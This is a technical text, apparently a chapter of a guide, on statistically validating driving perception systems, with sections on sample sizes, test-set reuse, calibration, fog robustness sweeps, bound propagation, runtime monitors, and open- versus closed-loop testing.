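h = 2 · (arcsin √M₁ − arcsin √M₂),

where M₁ and M₂ are the miss rates of two groups. For the daytime figures of Li and colleagues, h is 0.50 between children and adults. Between women and men at night, it is 0.07. The measure helps to rank differences but cannot replace a safety limit. A group with a miss rate of 0.2% differs from one with no misses by an h of only 0.09, although 0.2% may be far too high.

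### How many cases each group needs

A limit that applies to every group needs a full test for every group. The table assumes 95% confidence and no misses.

| Limit on miss rate | Independent cases per group | Natural sample if the group makes up 3% | Total for 20 separate groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | About 1,000 | 580 |
| 1% | 299 | About 10,000 | About 6,000 |
| 0.2% | About 1,500 | About 50,000 | About 30,000 |
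| 0.005% | About 60,000 | About 2 million | About 1.2 million |

Deliberately collecting cases from rare groups is much cheaper than waiting for them to turn up. But at the strictest limit, developers still can't collect enough cases for most groups, so they may have to accept a looser limit for each group and a strict one overall.

A team that tests many groups for differences is also likely to find some by chance. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm is 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of comparisons, which here gives 0.25%. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (2026) compared how often models changed their answer when only a person's skin tone changed. Several pairs of skin tones differed significantly, but nearly all of these differences were no longer significant after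 the correction.

This does not show that the groups are equally safe. The correction also makes real differences harder to detect, and a small group may show no significant difference just because it is small. To claim safety, one has to assume that each group is above its limit until the test shows otherwise.

If the detector must pass in all 20 groups, the team doesn't need to correct for running 20 tests, because a detector that is too weak in one group has at most a 5% chance of passing there. However, a good detector may fail this requirement. With a limit of 0.2%, 1,500 cases per group and no misses allowed, a detector ten times better than required has a 74% chance of passing any one group but only a 0.25% chance of passing all 20. If the team uses 3,900 cases per group and permits three misses in each, that detector passes all 20 about 85% of the time.

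The correction is needed again if the team tests the system in 20 conditions and releases it only in those where it passed. With 20 tests, a condition that is too dangerous could easily pass by chance. Dividing α by 20 roughly doubles the number of cases needed for a test without misses, from three divided by the limit to six divided by the limit.

### Using a test set more than once

Suppose a detector fails the test of Kläs and colleagues by missing 160 signs. The developers look at the missed signs, add similar images to the training data and retrain. The new version misses 120 signs on the same test set. The improvement may be general, or it may be mostly limited to those 160 signs, in which case the detector could still miss 155 in a new set of images. The binomial bound no longer applies, because the developers used the test results to change the detector.

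Choosing among versions causes the same problem, even if nobody looks at an image. If ten versions are all exactly at the limit and their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes a test at 95% confidence.

Experiments suggest that choosing training settings on the test data often inflates accuracy only modestly. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five small image and language benchmarks. In each run, they tried 30 training settings and compared the model that did best on the test data with the one that did best on separate validation data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, these were the same model in nearly half the runs. Choosing on the test data inflated accuracy on every benchmark, but usually by less than the ordinary variation between runs, and it hardly changed the ranking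 of the models.

These results are reassuring for benchmarks, where the ranking matters most. A safety test compares one detector with a fixed limit, so even a slightly inflated score can turn a fail into a pass. Developers also get far more information from the test set by studying the missed images than by searching over 30 settings. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), once each new model depends on earlier results, the guarantee from a held-out set becomes, in the worst case, exponentially weaker in the number of tests.

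The simplest remedy is a new test set for each version. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several and turning each one into validation data after its use, so that developers can still learn from its images. This takes a lot of data. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives the total for T versions as

n ≥ T · ln(2T/δ) / (2ε²),

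where ε is the permitted error in the estimated failure rate and δ is the probability of exceeding it for any version. With an error of one percentage point and δ = 5%, one version needs about 18,000 images and ten need about 300,000.

Another remedy is to reveal less about the held-out data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes Thresholdout, which compares a model's results on the training and held-out data. If they roughly agree, the analyst receives only the training result. Otherwise, the analyst receives the held-out result with random noise added. Thresholdout suits broad measures such as accuracy, but noise large enough to protect the held-out data could hide a failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

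For a release test, the independent team that holds the final test set can report only "pass" or "fail". If the developers stop at the first pass, they learn nothing before it except that earlier versions failed. It is then enough to fix a maximum number of attempts and divide α by it. At a limit of 10⁻⁵, ten attempts on the same set need about 530,000 cases in total, compared with 300,000 for a single attempt and 5.3 million for ten fresh sets with the same overall confidence. The drawback is that developers have to find the cause of each failure using their own data.

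### Whether confidence scores match accuracy

Downstream software may use a traffic sign detector's confidence scores, for example to decide whether to brake or wait for another frame. The detector is well calibrated if the scores match how often it is right, so about 90% of detections with a score of 0.9 should be real signs. Neural networks are often overconfident, partly because training keeps rewarding higher scores on examples they already classify correctly.

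To measure calibration, the tester groups detections from unseen images into ranges of confidence scores, then compares the average score in each group with the share of its detections that are correct. The table shows an illustrative result for 1,000 detections.

| Confidence range | Detections | Average score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.02 |
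| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 700 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 |

A plot of these values is called a reliability diagram. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the number of detections:

ECE = 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.06 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.049.

In the top score range, a gap of five percentage points means that 8% of detections are wrong when the scores imply 3%, more than twice as many. The expected calibration error (ECE) also changes with the choice of ranges, so the tester should report the gap for each range, with an uncertainty interval, and pay most attention to the scores at which the car acts.

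A common correction, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by a single number before converting them into confidences. The team chooses this number using data kept out of both training and the final test. The correction does not change how the detections rank by confidence, so it cannot recover a missed sign. Measuring the calibration of detections also gives no information about signs for which the detector reported no box.

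In the example of Kläs and colleagues, the dangerous output is a confident "no stop sign". A tester cannot use their 100,000 images to check whether that confidence is calibrated, because every image contains a stop sign, so every "no stop sign" answer is wrong. The tester needs images with and without stop signs, in the proportions the car will encounter.

Good calibration on average can hide poor calibration in one condition. Suppose nine tenths of the detections with a score of 0.97 come from clear weather, where 99% are correct, and one tenth from fog, where 79% are correct. Together, 97% are correct, so the ECE shows no gap, even though about one in five of these detections in fog is wrong.

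## Testing robustness and unfamiliar inputs

A held-out test set shows how often a detector fails in the mix of conditions its images contain. It gives little information about how fast the detector gets worse as fog thickens, or how it responds to a mattress in the road. Robustness tests use inputs that an ordinary test set rarely or never contains.

Natural disturbances, such as fog, glare or a dirty lens, come from the weather, the light or the camera. A tester can increase the strength of a disturbance step by step to find the point where the detector stops meeting its requirement. If the tester also knows how often each strength occurs on the road, they can calculate a failure rate from the results.

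Adversarial inputs are images that somebody has altered on purpose to make a network fail. A successful attack proves that the network can fail, but testers can't use it to estimate a failure rate because nobody knows how often attackers will try. If one attack method finds no failures, another still might.

Unfamiliar objects belong to no category in the training data. Testers can measure how the system handles the ones they thought of, but those are not a random sample of all the unfamiliar objects it might encounter.

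### A disturbance sweep

In a disturbance sweep, the tester applies one disturbance to the same images at increasing strength and records the score at each step. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) provides ready-made clips for this, with 12 kinds of camera degradation at five strengths. The 600 altered clips all come from ten originals, so they cover few scenes.

For the fog test in the BSI case, Hawkins uses a method that Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, developed for image classifiers. It adds haze to every pixel with the formula

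x′ = (1 − ε) · x + ε · C,

where x is the original pixel, C is the colour of the haze and ε is the haze level. At ε = 0 the image is unchanged, and at ε = 1 it is a single flat colour.

For each image, DeepCert searches for the haze level at which the network first gives a wrong answer. It starts at 0.5, moves to 0.75 if the answer is still right or 0.25 if it is wrong, and keeps halving the interval until it is narrower than 0.002. The results for all images form a curve of accuracy against haze.

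Paterson and colleagues tested six networks that distinguish seven German speed limit signs at different levels of haze. The network that was most accurate on clear images, at 98.8%, was less accurate than another once the haze level passed about 0.7. Haze seemed to have almost no effect on accuracy for one type of sign, but only because the two best networks classified even a completely blank image as that type. Stable accuracy as haze increases can therefore reflect a network's default answer rather than robustness.

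Hawkins reports that the selected detector, "Model 3b", maintains the required mean average precision of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. However, a speed-sign classifier in DeepCert has the same name, and DeepCert measures accuracy on images of single signs, not mean average precision. A real project would have to show that the haze results come from the detector used in the car and that they cover locating signs as well as classifying them.

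### What a haze level of 0.5 means in metres

The haze level has no unit, but the physics of fog links it to visibility. The share of an object's light that gets through the fog to the camera is t = exp(−β · d), where d is the distance and β is the density of the fog. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, use the usual definition of visibility, the distance at which 5% gets through. This gives

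V = −ln(0.05) / β ≈ 3 / β.

For a sign at a single distance, the haze level is ε = 1 − t, where t is the fraction of light that gets through. At ε = 0.5, half of the light gets through, so β · d = ln 2 and the visibility is about 4.3 times the distance to the sign. That haze level means a visibility of about 346 metres for a sign 80 metres away, but about 86 metres for a sign 20 metres away.

The table applies this to the three fog densities in *FogDrive* (2026), a synthetic driving dataset.

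| Visibility | Haze level of a sign at 80 m | Distance at which the level falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 346 m | 0.50 | 80 m |
| 165 m (light fog in FogDrive) | 0.77 | 38 m |
| 100 m (moderate) | 0.91 | 23 m |
| 50 m (dense) | 0.99 | 12 m |

The BSI requirement covers signs up to 80 metres away, so the result supports it only when visibility is at least about 346 metres. In FogDrive's light fog, the result covers signs only within 38 metres, but a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 55 metres to stop gently. The car could still brake harder or drive more slowly in fog.

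For fog, Hawkins instead requires the detector to spot stop signs at least as well as a competent human driver. Testers would have to show people the same images for the same short time and count how many signs they miss, because a haze level of 0.5 alone cannot establish that the detector meets this standard.

### Whether synthetic haze affects a network as fog does

The DeepCert formula applies fog evenly across the whole image, whereas real fog hides distant things more than near ones. The formula also fades the camera's noise together with the scene. In real fog, the light weakens before it reaches the sensor, which then adds noise at full strength. A network might therefore detect a faint road sign in a synthetic image but miss it in a real one. Pais and colleagues similarly found that darkened photographs gave less realistic results when they left out the noise.

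Simulated fog can be inaccurate even when it accounts for distance. *SynFog* (2024) compared photographs from a fog chamber with simulated ones and found that the standard scattering model did not reproduce the changes in the real images as the fog thickened.

People's judgement of realism is a poor substitute for such measurements. In 440 comparisons, 22 people judged Mohamed and Huang's synthetic fog more realistic than an older version 93% of the time. Yet when the two kinds were used to prepare detectors for real fog, the detectors' scores showed no statistically significant difference. Training on the newer synthetic fog alone gave slightly lower scores on real foggy images than training on clear images, although all the scores were very low.

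*GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) tested models that answer questions about driving videos. Gemma 4 31B beat Cosmos-Reason2 32B by 3.4 to 7.0 percentage points in synthetic rain, snow, night and fog, but trailed it by 5.2 to 7.4 points in real footage of the same conditions. The scenes and questions also differed between the two sets, so the reversal cannot be attributed to the weather alone.

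The training experiment by He and colleagues is more informative because it used the same two test sets throughout. Some training on synthetic weather raised one model's score on real videos from 76.7% to 81.1%. But with a high learning rate, extending training from half a pass through the data to two passes raised the score on synthetic videos from 85.7% to 87.4% and lowered the score on real videos from 77.8% to 75.0%. A developer who keeps tuning a detector to do better on synthetic tests could therefore make it worse on the road.

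A sweep is still useful for comparing versions and finding where performance starts to drop. To draw conclusions about real fog, the team has to check some of the sweep's points against real images with known visibility. Such images are scarce because real fog datasets typically don't record visibility, as *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) points out. Severity levels from different benchmarks do not help either, because they are defined differently, according to *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026).

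A fog chamber can supply a few such points. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes a 30-metre-long chamber in Clermont-Ferrand with continuous visibility measurement. A sign 28 centimetres wide at 30 metres looks as large as a 75-centimetre sign at 80 metres. If visibility in the chamber is set to 130 metres, the small sign also loses the same share of its contrast as the larger sign would in the fog with 346-metre visibility. If the detector misses the small sign about as often as it misses signs in synthetic images at level 0.5, the team has some evidence for that point on the curve, although the chamber's lighting differs from daylight.

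Each sensor needs its own sweep of test conditions because the same fog affects each one differently. Fog that halves the light reaching a camera cuts the lidar return to a quarter, because the lidar pulse crosses the fog twice. Droplets can also reflect the pulse and create false points close to the car. *FogDrive* adds synthetic fog to its camera and lidar data but leaves its radar data unchanged, because a synthetic effect on radar would not match a real failure.

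### Crafted inputs

One common attack, the fast gradient sign method, calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that does. The usual measure of robustness is the most that every pixel can change without altering the network's answer.

This measure predicts little about how well a network copes with weather. Paterson and colleagues calculated it for two small networks and compared it with the haze each could withstand. For one image, a change of 0.002 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 was enough to make the first network give a wrong answer, while the second withstood changes up to 0.006. By this measure, the second was three times as robust. In haze, however, the first gave the right answer up to a level of 0.62 and the second only up to 0.53. For another image, both networks had the same limit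 of 0.002, but one tolerated twice as much haze as the other.

An attacker rarely controls the pixels of a car's camera but could put stickers on a stop sign. Tests therefore need to include physically altered objects, seen from several distances and angles.

A network can also learn to resist one attack without becoming robust in general. *RESBev* (2026), which concerns networks that build a bird's-eye view of the traffic, tests for this by withholding some disturbances from training. The training includes fog, excess brightness, lost frames and two attacks. The test adds snow, darkness, noise, a failed camera and a third attack.

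### Bound propagation

Testing checks selected inputs, while formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a set. The set needs a mathematical description, such as "this image with any haze level from 0 to 0.5". Bound propagation starts with that range and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the network's output.

Suppose a tiny network takes a disturbance strength s between 0 and 1 and produces a steering deviation y. It has one neuron with the output h = max(0, s − 0.5), and the deviation is

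y = s − 2h.

The deviation is 0 at s = 0 and again at s = 1, where h is 0.5, so the network passes a test at either end.

To bound everything in between, the method replaces the bend in h with straight lines above and below it. Over the whole range, h lies between 0 and 0.5 · s. The deviation y therefore lies between s − s = 0 and s, and so between 0 and 1.

This bound is correct but too wide. Splitting the range of s at 0.5 makes it exact. For s up to 0.5, h is 0, so y = s. For s from 0.5 upwards, h = s − 0.5, so y = 1 − s. In both cases y lies between 0 and 0.5. The largest deviation is 0.5, halfway between the two tests.

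If the permitted deviation is 0.6, the network is safe, but only the divided bound proves it. If the permitted deviation is 0.4, the network is unsafe, even though it steers perfectly at both ends. A bound can be wider than the true range but never narrower, so a safe network may fail the check, but a network that breaks the limit anywhere in the set cannot pass.

DeepCert's halving search can miss such a case. If a network gives the right answer at a haze level of 0.5, the search moves upwards and never checks 0.3. Paterson and colleagues therefore also used a solver that covers every level up to a limit. For 30 images and their two smallest networks, the solver found the same thresholds as the halving search.

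### Steering in conditions between the test cases

Ghalan and colleagues applied bound propagation to steering in CARLA, a driving simulator. They used small networks that convert a camera image directly into a steering command. For each of two roads, a highway and an urban arterial, they trained one network only on clear conditions and another also on fog, night and low sun.

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, so a centred car can drift 0.668 metres before it crosses a line. A constant steering error Δδ that lasts T seconds moves the car sideways by

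y = v² · T² · Δδ / (2L),

where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles. At the study's speed of 20 mph and with T = 1.85 seconds, an error of 0.84 degrees uses up the 0.668 metres.

One dial, s, sets the strength of the disturbance. The simulator renders a clear image and a degraded image from the same camera position, and s blends them:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_degraded − x_clear).

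The calculation divides the range of strengths s, from 0 to 1, into 16 pieces and bounds how far the steering can move from its value on the clear image for any s in that range. It then averages over the route, because a brief error that soon reverses hardly moves the car. On the arterial, it covers 133 camera positions, each with its own value of s. Testing only ten strengths at each position would require 10¹³³ combinations, while the calculation takes a few minutes on one graphics processor.

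The table compares the bound with laps in the simulator. Distances are the largest drift from the centre of the lane.

| Network | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear training only | 0.40 m, certified | Left the lane, not certified | Left the lane, not certified |
| Highway, mixed training | 0.11 m, certified | 0.26 m, certified | 0.16 m, certified |
| Arterial, clear training only | Left the lane, not certified | Left the lane, not certified | Left the lane, not certified |
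| Arterial, mixed training | 0.59 m, not certified | 0.30 m, not certified | 0.67 m, certified |

The two methods agree in ten of the twelve cases. The six highway cases are weaker evidence because Ghalan and colleagues chose T from the laps on that road, although a moderately different value would not have changed the results there. They used the same value on the arterial.

In the two cases of disagreement, the bound covers more conditions than a lap can. It allows the strength of the fog or darkness to change at every camera position, about every 14 metres, and the worst pattern exceeds the limit by 18% in fog and 21% at night. Fog can be patchy, but changes between day and night over such short distances are unrealistic.

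The certified case in low sun also needs careful interpretation, because the car used its entire margin. The bound limits only how much the network's steering can differ from its steering on clear images, and the car already drifted 0.40 metres in clear conditions with the same network. Such a certificate therefore does not prove that the car stays in its lane.

Calculating a bound only at the captured conditions can miss deviations above the limit, as the network with clear training on the arterial shows. Its average deviation was 0.69 times the limit in full fog and 0.37 times in full low sun, so it would have passed a check at those two points. But the deviation peaks at intermediate strengths, reaching 1.01 times the limit in fog at s = 0.41 and 1.87 times the limit in low sun at s = 0.60. As in the small example, the deviation does not grow steadily with s because neurons become active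 at different strengths, and their effects can cancel out at full strength.

Ghalan and colleagues use these peaks to explain why the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. That explanation doesn't work, because the peaks are at intermediate strengths and the laps were driven in full fog and full low sun. The car may instead have left its lane on a stretch where the steering was much worse than its average over the route. Nobody has yet run laps with the network at the intermediate strengths, so the failures there remain predictions.

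A blend also differs from thinner fog because its equivalent visibility depends on how far away an object is. If the full fog has a visibility of 100 metres, a half-strength blend gives an object 20 metres away the contrast it would have at a visibility of about 235 metres. For an object 80 metres away, the equivalent is about 395 metres. The study had first tried a physical fog formula, which reproduced the simulator's fog quite well, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's.

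The method is still far from ready for production cars. The four networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons with a bend like the one in the example, and they only steer, at a constant 20 mph. The permitted steering error shrinks with the square of the speed, so for the same T it would be one ninth as large at 60 mph, or less than 0.1 degrees. All images came from the simulator, and the study left out rain because a blend of two images cannot represent its random pattern. When Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more mixed networks for the arterial and applied a stricter driving test, none passed.

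### Validating runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks the inputs or outputs of a network while the car drives and raises an alarm when they look doubtful. The car can then slow down or rely on another sensor. To validate a monitor, the test team measures how many failures it misses, how many false alarms it raises and how much time the car has to respond after an alarm.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates whether a lidar detector has missed any road users in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The monitor bases its estimate on a summary of the detector's internal activity over several frames. About 15% of the 6,019 test frames contained a miss. The table shows the false alarms at different settings and the share of alarms that were correct, calculated from those results.

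| Frames with a miss that trigger an alarm | Frames without a miss that trigger an alarm | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

A random alarm would be correct 15% of the time, so even the best setting in the table is only modestly better. Using several frames helped, since a single-frame version had a false alarm rate of 81.8% at the strictest setting. The detector's own confidence did worse than chance, probably because frames with a miss tend to contain more objects, including more that the detector detects with high confidence.

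Warning time needs a separate test. Yatbaz and colleagues also trained monitors to predict misses up to 2.5 seconds ahead, and these were only slightly worse at distinguishing the two kinds of frame. A car at 50 km/h covers 35 metres in that time, enough to stop with fairly firm braking. But an alarm also counts as a correct prediction if the detector is already missing a pedestrian and continues to do so. A better test would count only misses that had not begun when the alarm was raised, and would measure the time from the alarm to the last moment when braking still helps.

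*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses three related measures to evaluate monitors: safety gain, the share of images in which the monitor catches an error; residual hazard, the share in which an error gets through; and availability cost, the share in which the monitor rejects a correct output. It compares four trained monitors with one that raises alarms at random. None of the four had a higher safety gain than the random monitor, though some raised far fewer false alarms.

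The results for dangerous errors, in which the detector missed a stopped car ahead, show that the choice of measure strongly affects which monitor looks best. The paper favours its own monitor because it rejected only 3% of images unnecessarily, but that monitor caught none of the dangerous errors. A neural network caught about 85% of them but rejected 77% of images unnecessarily. The test contained only about a dozen such errors, so these percentages are very uncertain. A fair comparison would set each monitor against a random one that raises the same number of alarms.

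The shortage of errors is a general problem, because a monitor's detection rate can only be measured on failures. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches more than 90% of missed signs, it must catch all of 29 independent misses. If the detector misses 0.2% of signs, the team needs about 14,500 signs to collect 29 misses. False alarms are easier to count, but even a low rate can produce too many. At ten frames per second, a rate of 1% produces 360 an hour.

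Another type of monitor compares the outputs of several perception models. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes one that compares them within a zone around the car and raises an alarm if they disagree by more than the hazard analysis allows. The size of the zone depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. This type of monitor cannot detect an object that all the models miss, so its test must include objects and weather that are difficult for all of them.

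### The limits of testing with unfamiliar objects

Many monitors try to recognise inputs that differ from the training data (out-of-distribution inputs). Testers usually collect a set of unusual objects and count how many the monitor flags. These objects should differ from any used to train the monitor. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), for example, used everyday objects from an image collection for training and included real boxes and pallets on the road in the test.

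The test also needs plenty of ordinary scenes to reveal false alarms. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports a lidar method that found armchairs, fallen branches and yoga mats, while two earlier methods also flagged tree trunks in forests. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) reports that manhole covers and lane markings can set off false alarms in camera images, and one of its remedies is to ignore anything smaller than 200 pixels. If a camera shows a 75-centimetre sign 10 pixels wide at 80 metres, that filter would also hide a box of the same size until the car was about 57 metres away.

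A monitor that catches 95% of the unfamiliar objects in a test may not catch 95% of those on the road. Kläs and colleagues argue that nobody can justify an absolute detection rate for unfamiliar inputs, because there is no representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions. A team can still measure the false alarm rate, because it has a sample of normal driving, and it can compare two monitors on the same objects.

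Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Many monitors measure how uncertain a classifier is, or how far its internal features lie from those seen in training. Neither is the same as measuring whether an input is unfamiliar. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the picture contains a feature that separates the two animals. More data and larger models do not remove this mismatch.

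*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) confirms that perfect detection is impossible in general if familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. However, it proves that a monitor can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs under certain conditions, for example if the two never overlap and the data are smoothly distributed. Nobody has shown that these conditions hold for street scenes.

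Some departures from the intended conditions can be measured without any judgement about what looks unfamiliar. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) expresses the operating limits of a parking system as values the car can check, such as light in lux, rain in centimetres per hour and visibility in metres. A tester can then use a calibrated instrument to check how often the car wrongly classifies conditions as within these limits.

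The limits still need review. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also derived some limits automatically from simulated drives. If "fog" in the resulting rules means visibility, as it does in their table of limits, one rule permits driving in heavy rain when visibility is below 2,615 metres but forbids it when visibility is better.

The clearest example of a quantifiable departure from the intended conditions is a car leaving a mapped area. The stop-sign detector of Kläs and colleagues is meant for Germany, and a satellite position shows whether the car has crossed the border. They assume that such crossings make up half of all use outside the intended conditions and that the position check detects 99% of them, so it detects 49.5% of all such use. The other half includes changes such as a new stop-sign design, which a position check cannot detect.

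## Testing in simulation and in the vehicle

The tests described so far use images that stay the same whatever the detector reports. In a moving car, the detector's output affects steering and braking, which changes the next image. Some errors disappear in this feedback loop and others grow, so a component's miss rate alone does not determine how safe the car is.

Missing a stop sign does no harm if the car is already braking for a queue at the junction. Steering shows how an error can grow. Suppose a network pushes the car 1 centimetre off its path at every step, five times a second. In an open-loop test, where outputs do not affect later inputs, the network sees only recorded images from the middle of the lane, and the tester measures the same 1 centimetre each time. On the road, the errors add up:

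eₖ₊₁ = a · eₖ + 1 cm,

where eₖ is the car's distance from the centre after k steps and a describes how the network reacts to being off-centre. If it corrects a tenth of the distance at each step, a is 0.9 and the car settles 10 centimetres from the centre. If the unfamiliar view makes it steer slightly further out, a might be 1.1. The car then drifts about 71 centimetres in 22 steps, or 4.4 seconds, which is enough to cross the line in the lane that Ghalan and colleagues used. The open-loop test gives both networks the same score because it never places the car off-centre.

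*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives further reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. Open-loop scores often penalise a planner for a valid choice that the recorded driver did not make, such as waiting behind a cyclist instead of overtaking. Recorded road users also cannot react to the car. Closed-loop results depend on the simulator, the controller that turns a path into steering, and chance, as well as on the planner.

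### The same planners in open and closed loop

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for planners that other researchers tested both open-loop and closed-loop. The open-loop error in the table is the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove. The driving score, measured on short routes in the CARLA simulator, is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for each infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian.

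| Planner | Open-loop error | Closed-loop driving score | Routes without an infraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.7 | 9.5% |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.8 | 30.7% |
| VAD | 0.91 | 39.4 | 10.0% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.9 | 48.2% |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.9 | 28.1% |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.9 | 30.7% |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.6 | 7.7% |

UniAD stayed closest to the human path but had the second-lowest driving score. The rank correlation between path error and driving score is −0.14, where −1 would mean that a smaller error always went with a better score. The paper's text gives −0.36, which does not match its table. With seven planners, neither value differs reliably from zero.

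A planner can get a good open-loop score without any information about the road. Wang and colleagues cite a small network that received only the car's own speed and acceleration and matched the best open-loop results on the nuScenes dataset. On most recorded roads, the car's current motion is a good predictor of what the driver did next.

Open-loop scores are better measures when they assess danger instead of similarity to a human driver. The NAVSIM benchmark scores a planned four-second trajectory on collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, progress and comfort. Across eight planners, its combined score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score. SafeDrive was an exception, with the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road and the third-best combined score, but only fifth place in closed loop.

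Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly. That explanation is doubtful because, by their own account, the version of the closed-loop test used for these eight planners records slow driving separately and leaves it out of the driving score. They also found that progress predicted the driving score better than collision avoidance did, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.45. But all eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, which is little variation to correlate with the driving score. A validation team should in any case report collisions separately, because a driving score measures progress toward the destination as well as safety.

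These numbers come from different papers, which may have used different versions of the same planner. *DriveE2E* (2025) avoids this problem by testing five models in both open loop and closed loop on one benchmark. AD-MLP had the largest open-loop error and also performed worst in closed loop. UniAD performed best in closed loop, with a success rate of 47%, but its ranking relative to VAD was not consistent between the open-loop and closed-loop results.

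Open-loop tests are more dependable for comparing versions of one planner. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together as one family of models received more data and computing power. The relationship did not hold across different architectures. A developer can therefore use open-loop tests, which take few resources, to discard weak versions, then test the rest in closed loop. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats open-loop scores as auxiliary because they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or recovery from a mistake.

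### A car that detected the flood and drove on

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) describes the recall of 3,791 vehicles that followed, which the US road safety regulator published in May. On faster roads, the vehicles could drive into standing water because they might detect it and slow down but not stop.

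The water detector would have passed a test on its own because it reported the water. The car responded wrongly, and this could have at least two causes. The planner might respond to all water by slowing down, or it might have a correct rule for deep water but receive a poor estimate of the depth. To tell these apart, a tester can repeat the scene in simulation and give the planner the true position and depth of the water. If the car still drives in, the planner is at fault. If it stops, the detector's report was too vague or too late for the planner to act on.

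Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme, similarly allows simulations in its virtual crash-avoidance tests to assume perfect perception. Such a test measures only the car's response, so a car could pass it and still hit a pedestrian its cameras missed, just as the robotaxis could pass a water detection test and still enter the flood.

Waymo restricted its vehicles on the day of the incident by changing their weather-related controls and maps. Such restrictions keep cars away from floods, but a car may still meet one that nobody has mapped. The vehicle-level requirement should therefore specify where the car has to stop. At 40 mph, with a half-second delay and braking at 4 m/s², stopping takes about 49 metres. The tests need to vary the speed, the depth of the water and the distance at which the water becomes visible, and to include roads where a crest hides the water until the car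 is less than 49 metres away.

### What makes a simulator credible

A test team cannot try every combination on real flooded roads, so most of these runs have to take place in a simulator. Before relying on the results, the team must show that the simulator is accurate enough for the question being tested. A simulator may predict braking distances on wet asphalt well but render reflections too poorly to test whether the camera detects the water. The team therefore has to state which decision the simulation supports, which conditions it covers and how much error is acceptable for that decision.

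The most direct way to check a simulator is to run the same manoeuvre in it and on a track. Suppose a team compares 20 emergency stops and has decided that the average simulated stopping distance must be within 1 metre of the real one. The simulated stops are 0.3 metres shorter on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.6 metres. The 90% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −0.53 to −0.07 metres. The whole interval lies within the 1-metre limit, so the difference is acceptable, even though an ordinary significance test would detect it.

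With only four pairs, an average difference of 0.5 metres and a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, the interval runs from −1.3 to 2.3 metres. The difference is now not statistically significant, although the simulator could be wrong by more than 2 metres. *Practical validation of synthetic pre-crash scenarios* (2026) makes the same objection to significance tests and instead assesses whether simulated scenarios are similar enough for their purpose. It uses a Bayesian method with a "region of practical equivalence", the range of differences that would not matter.

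A simulator that is accurate on average can still be wrong on individual runs. In the example with 20 stops, about one simulated stop in seven would be off by more than a metre if the differences follow a normal distribution. Most of those would be too short, which makes the car look safer than it is. If the car stops 50 centimetres from a simulated pedestrian, the team can't count the run as a pass, because the team has to require a clearance larger than the simulator's likely error.

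Simulated sensor data needs a separate comparison with real data, and visual similarity is a poor guide. Ghalan and colleagues abandoned a fog formula because their steering network overreacted to it, although the formula accounted for about 85% of the variation in the road area of CARLA's own foggy images. It is more useful to compare the network's outputs on real and simulated images of the same scene, such as its miss rate at each distance from a stop sign.

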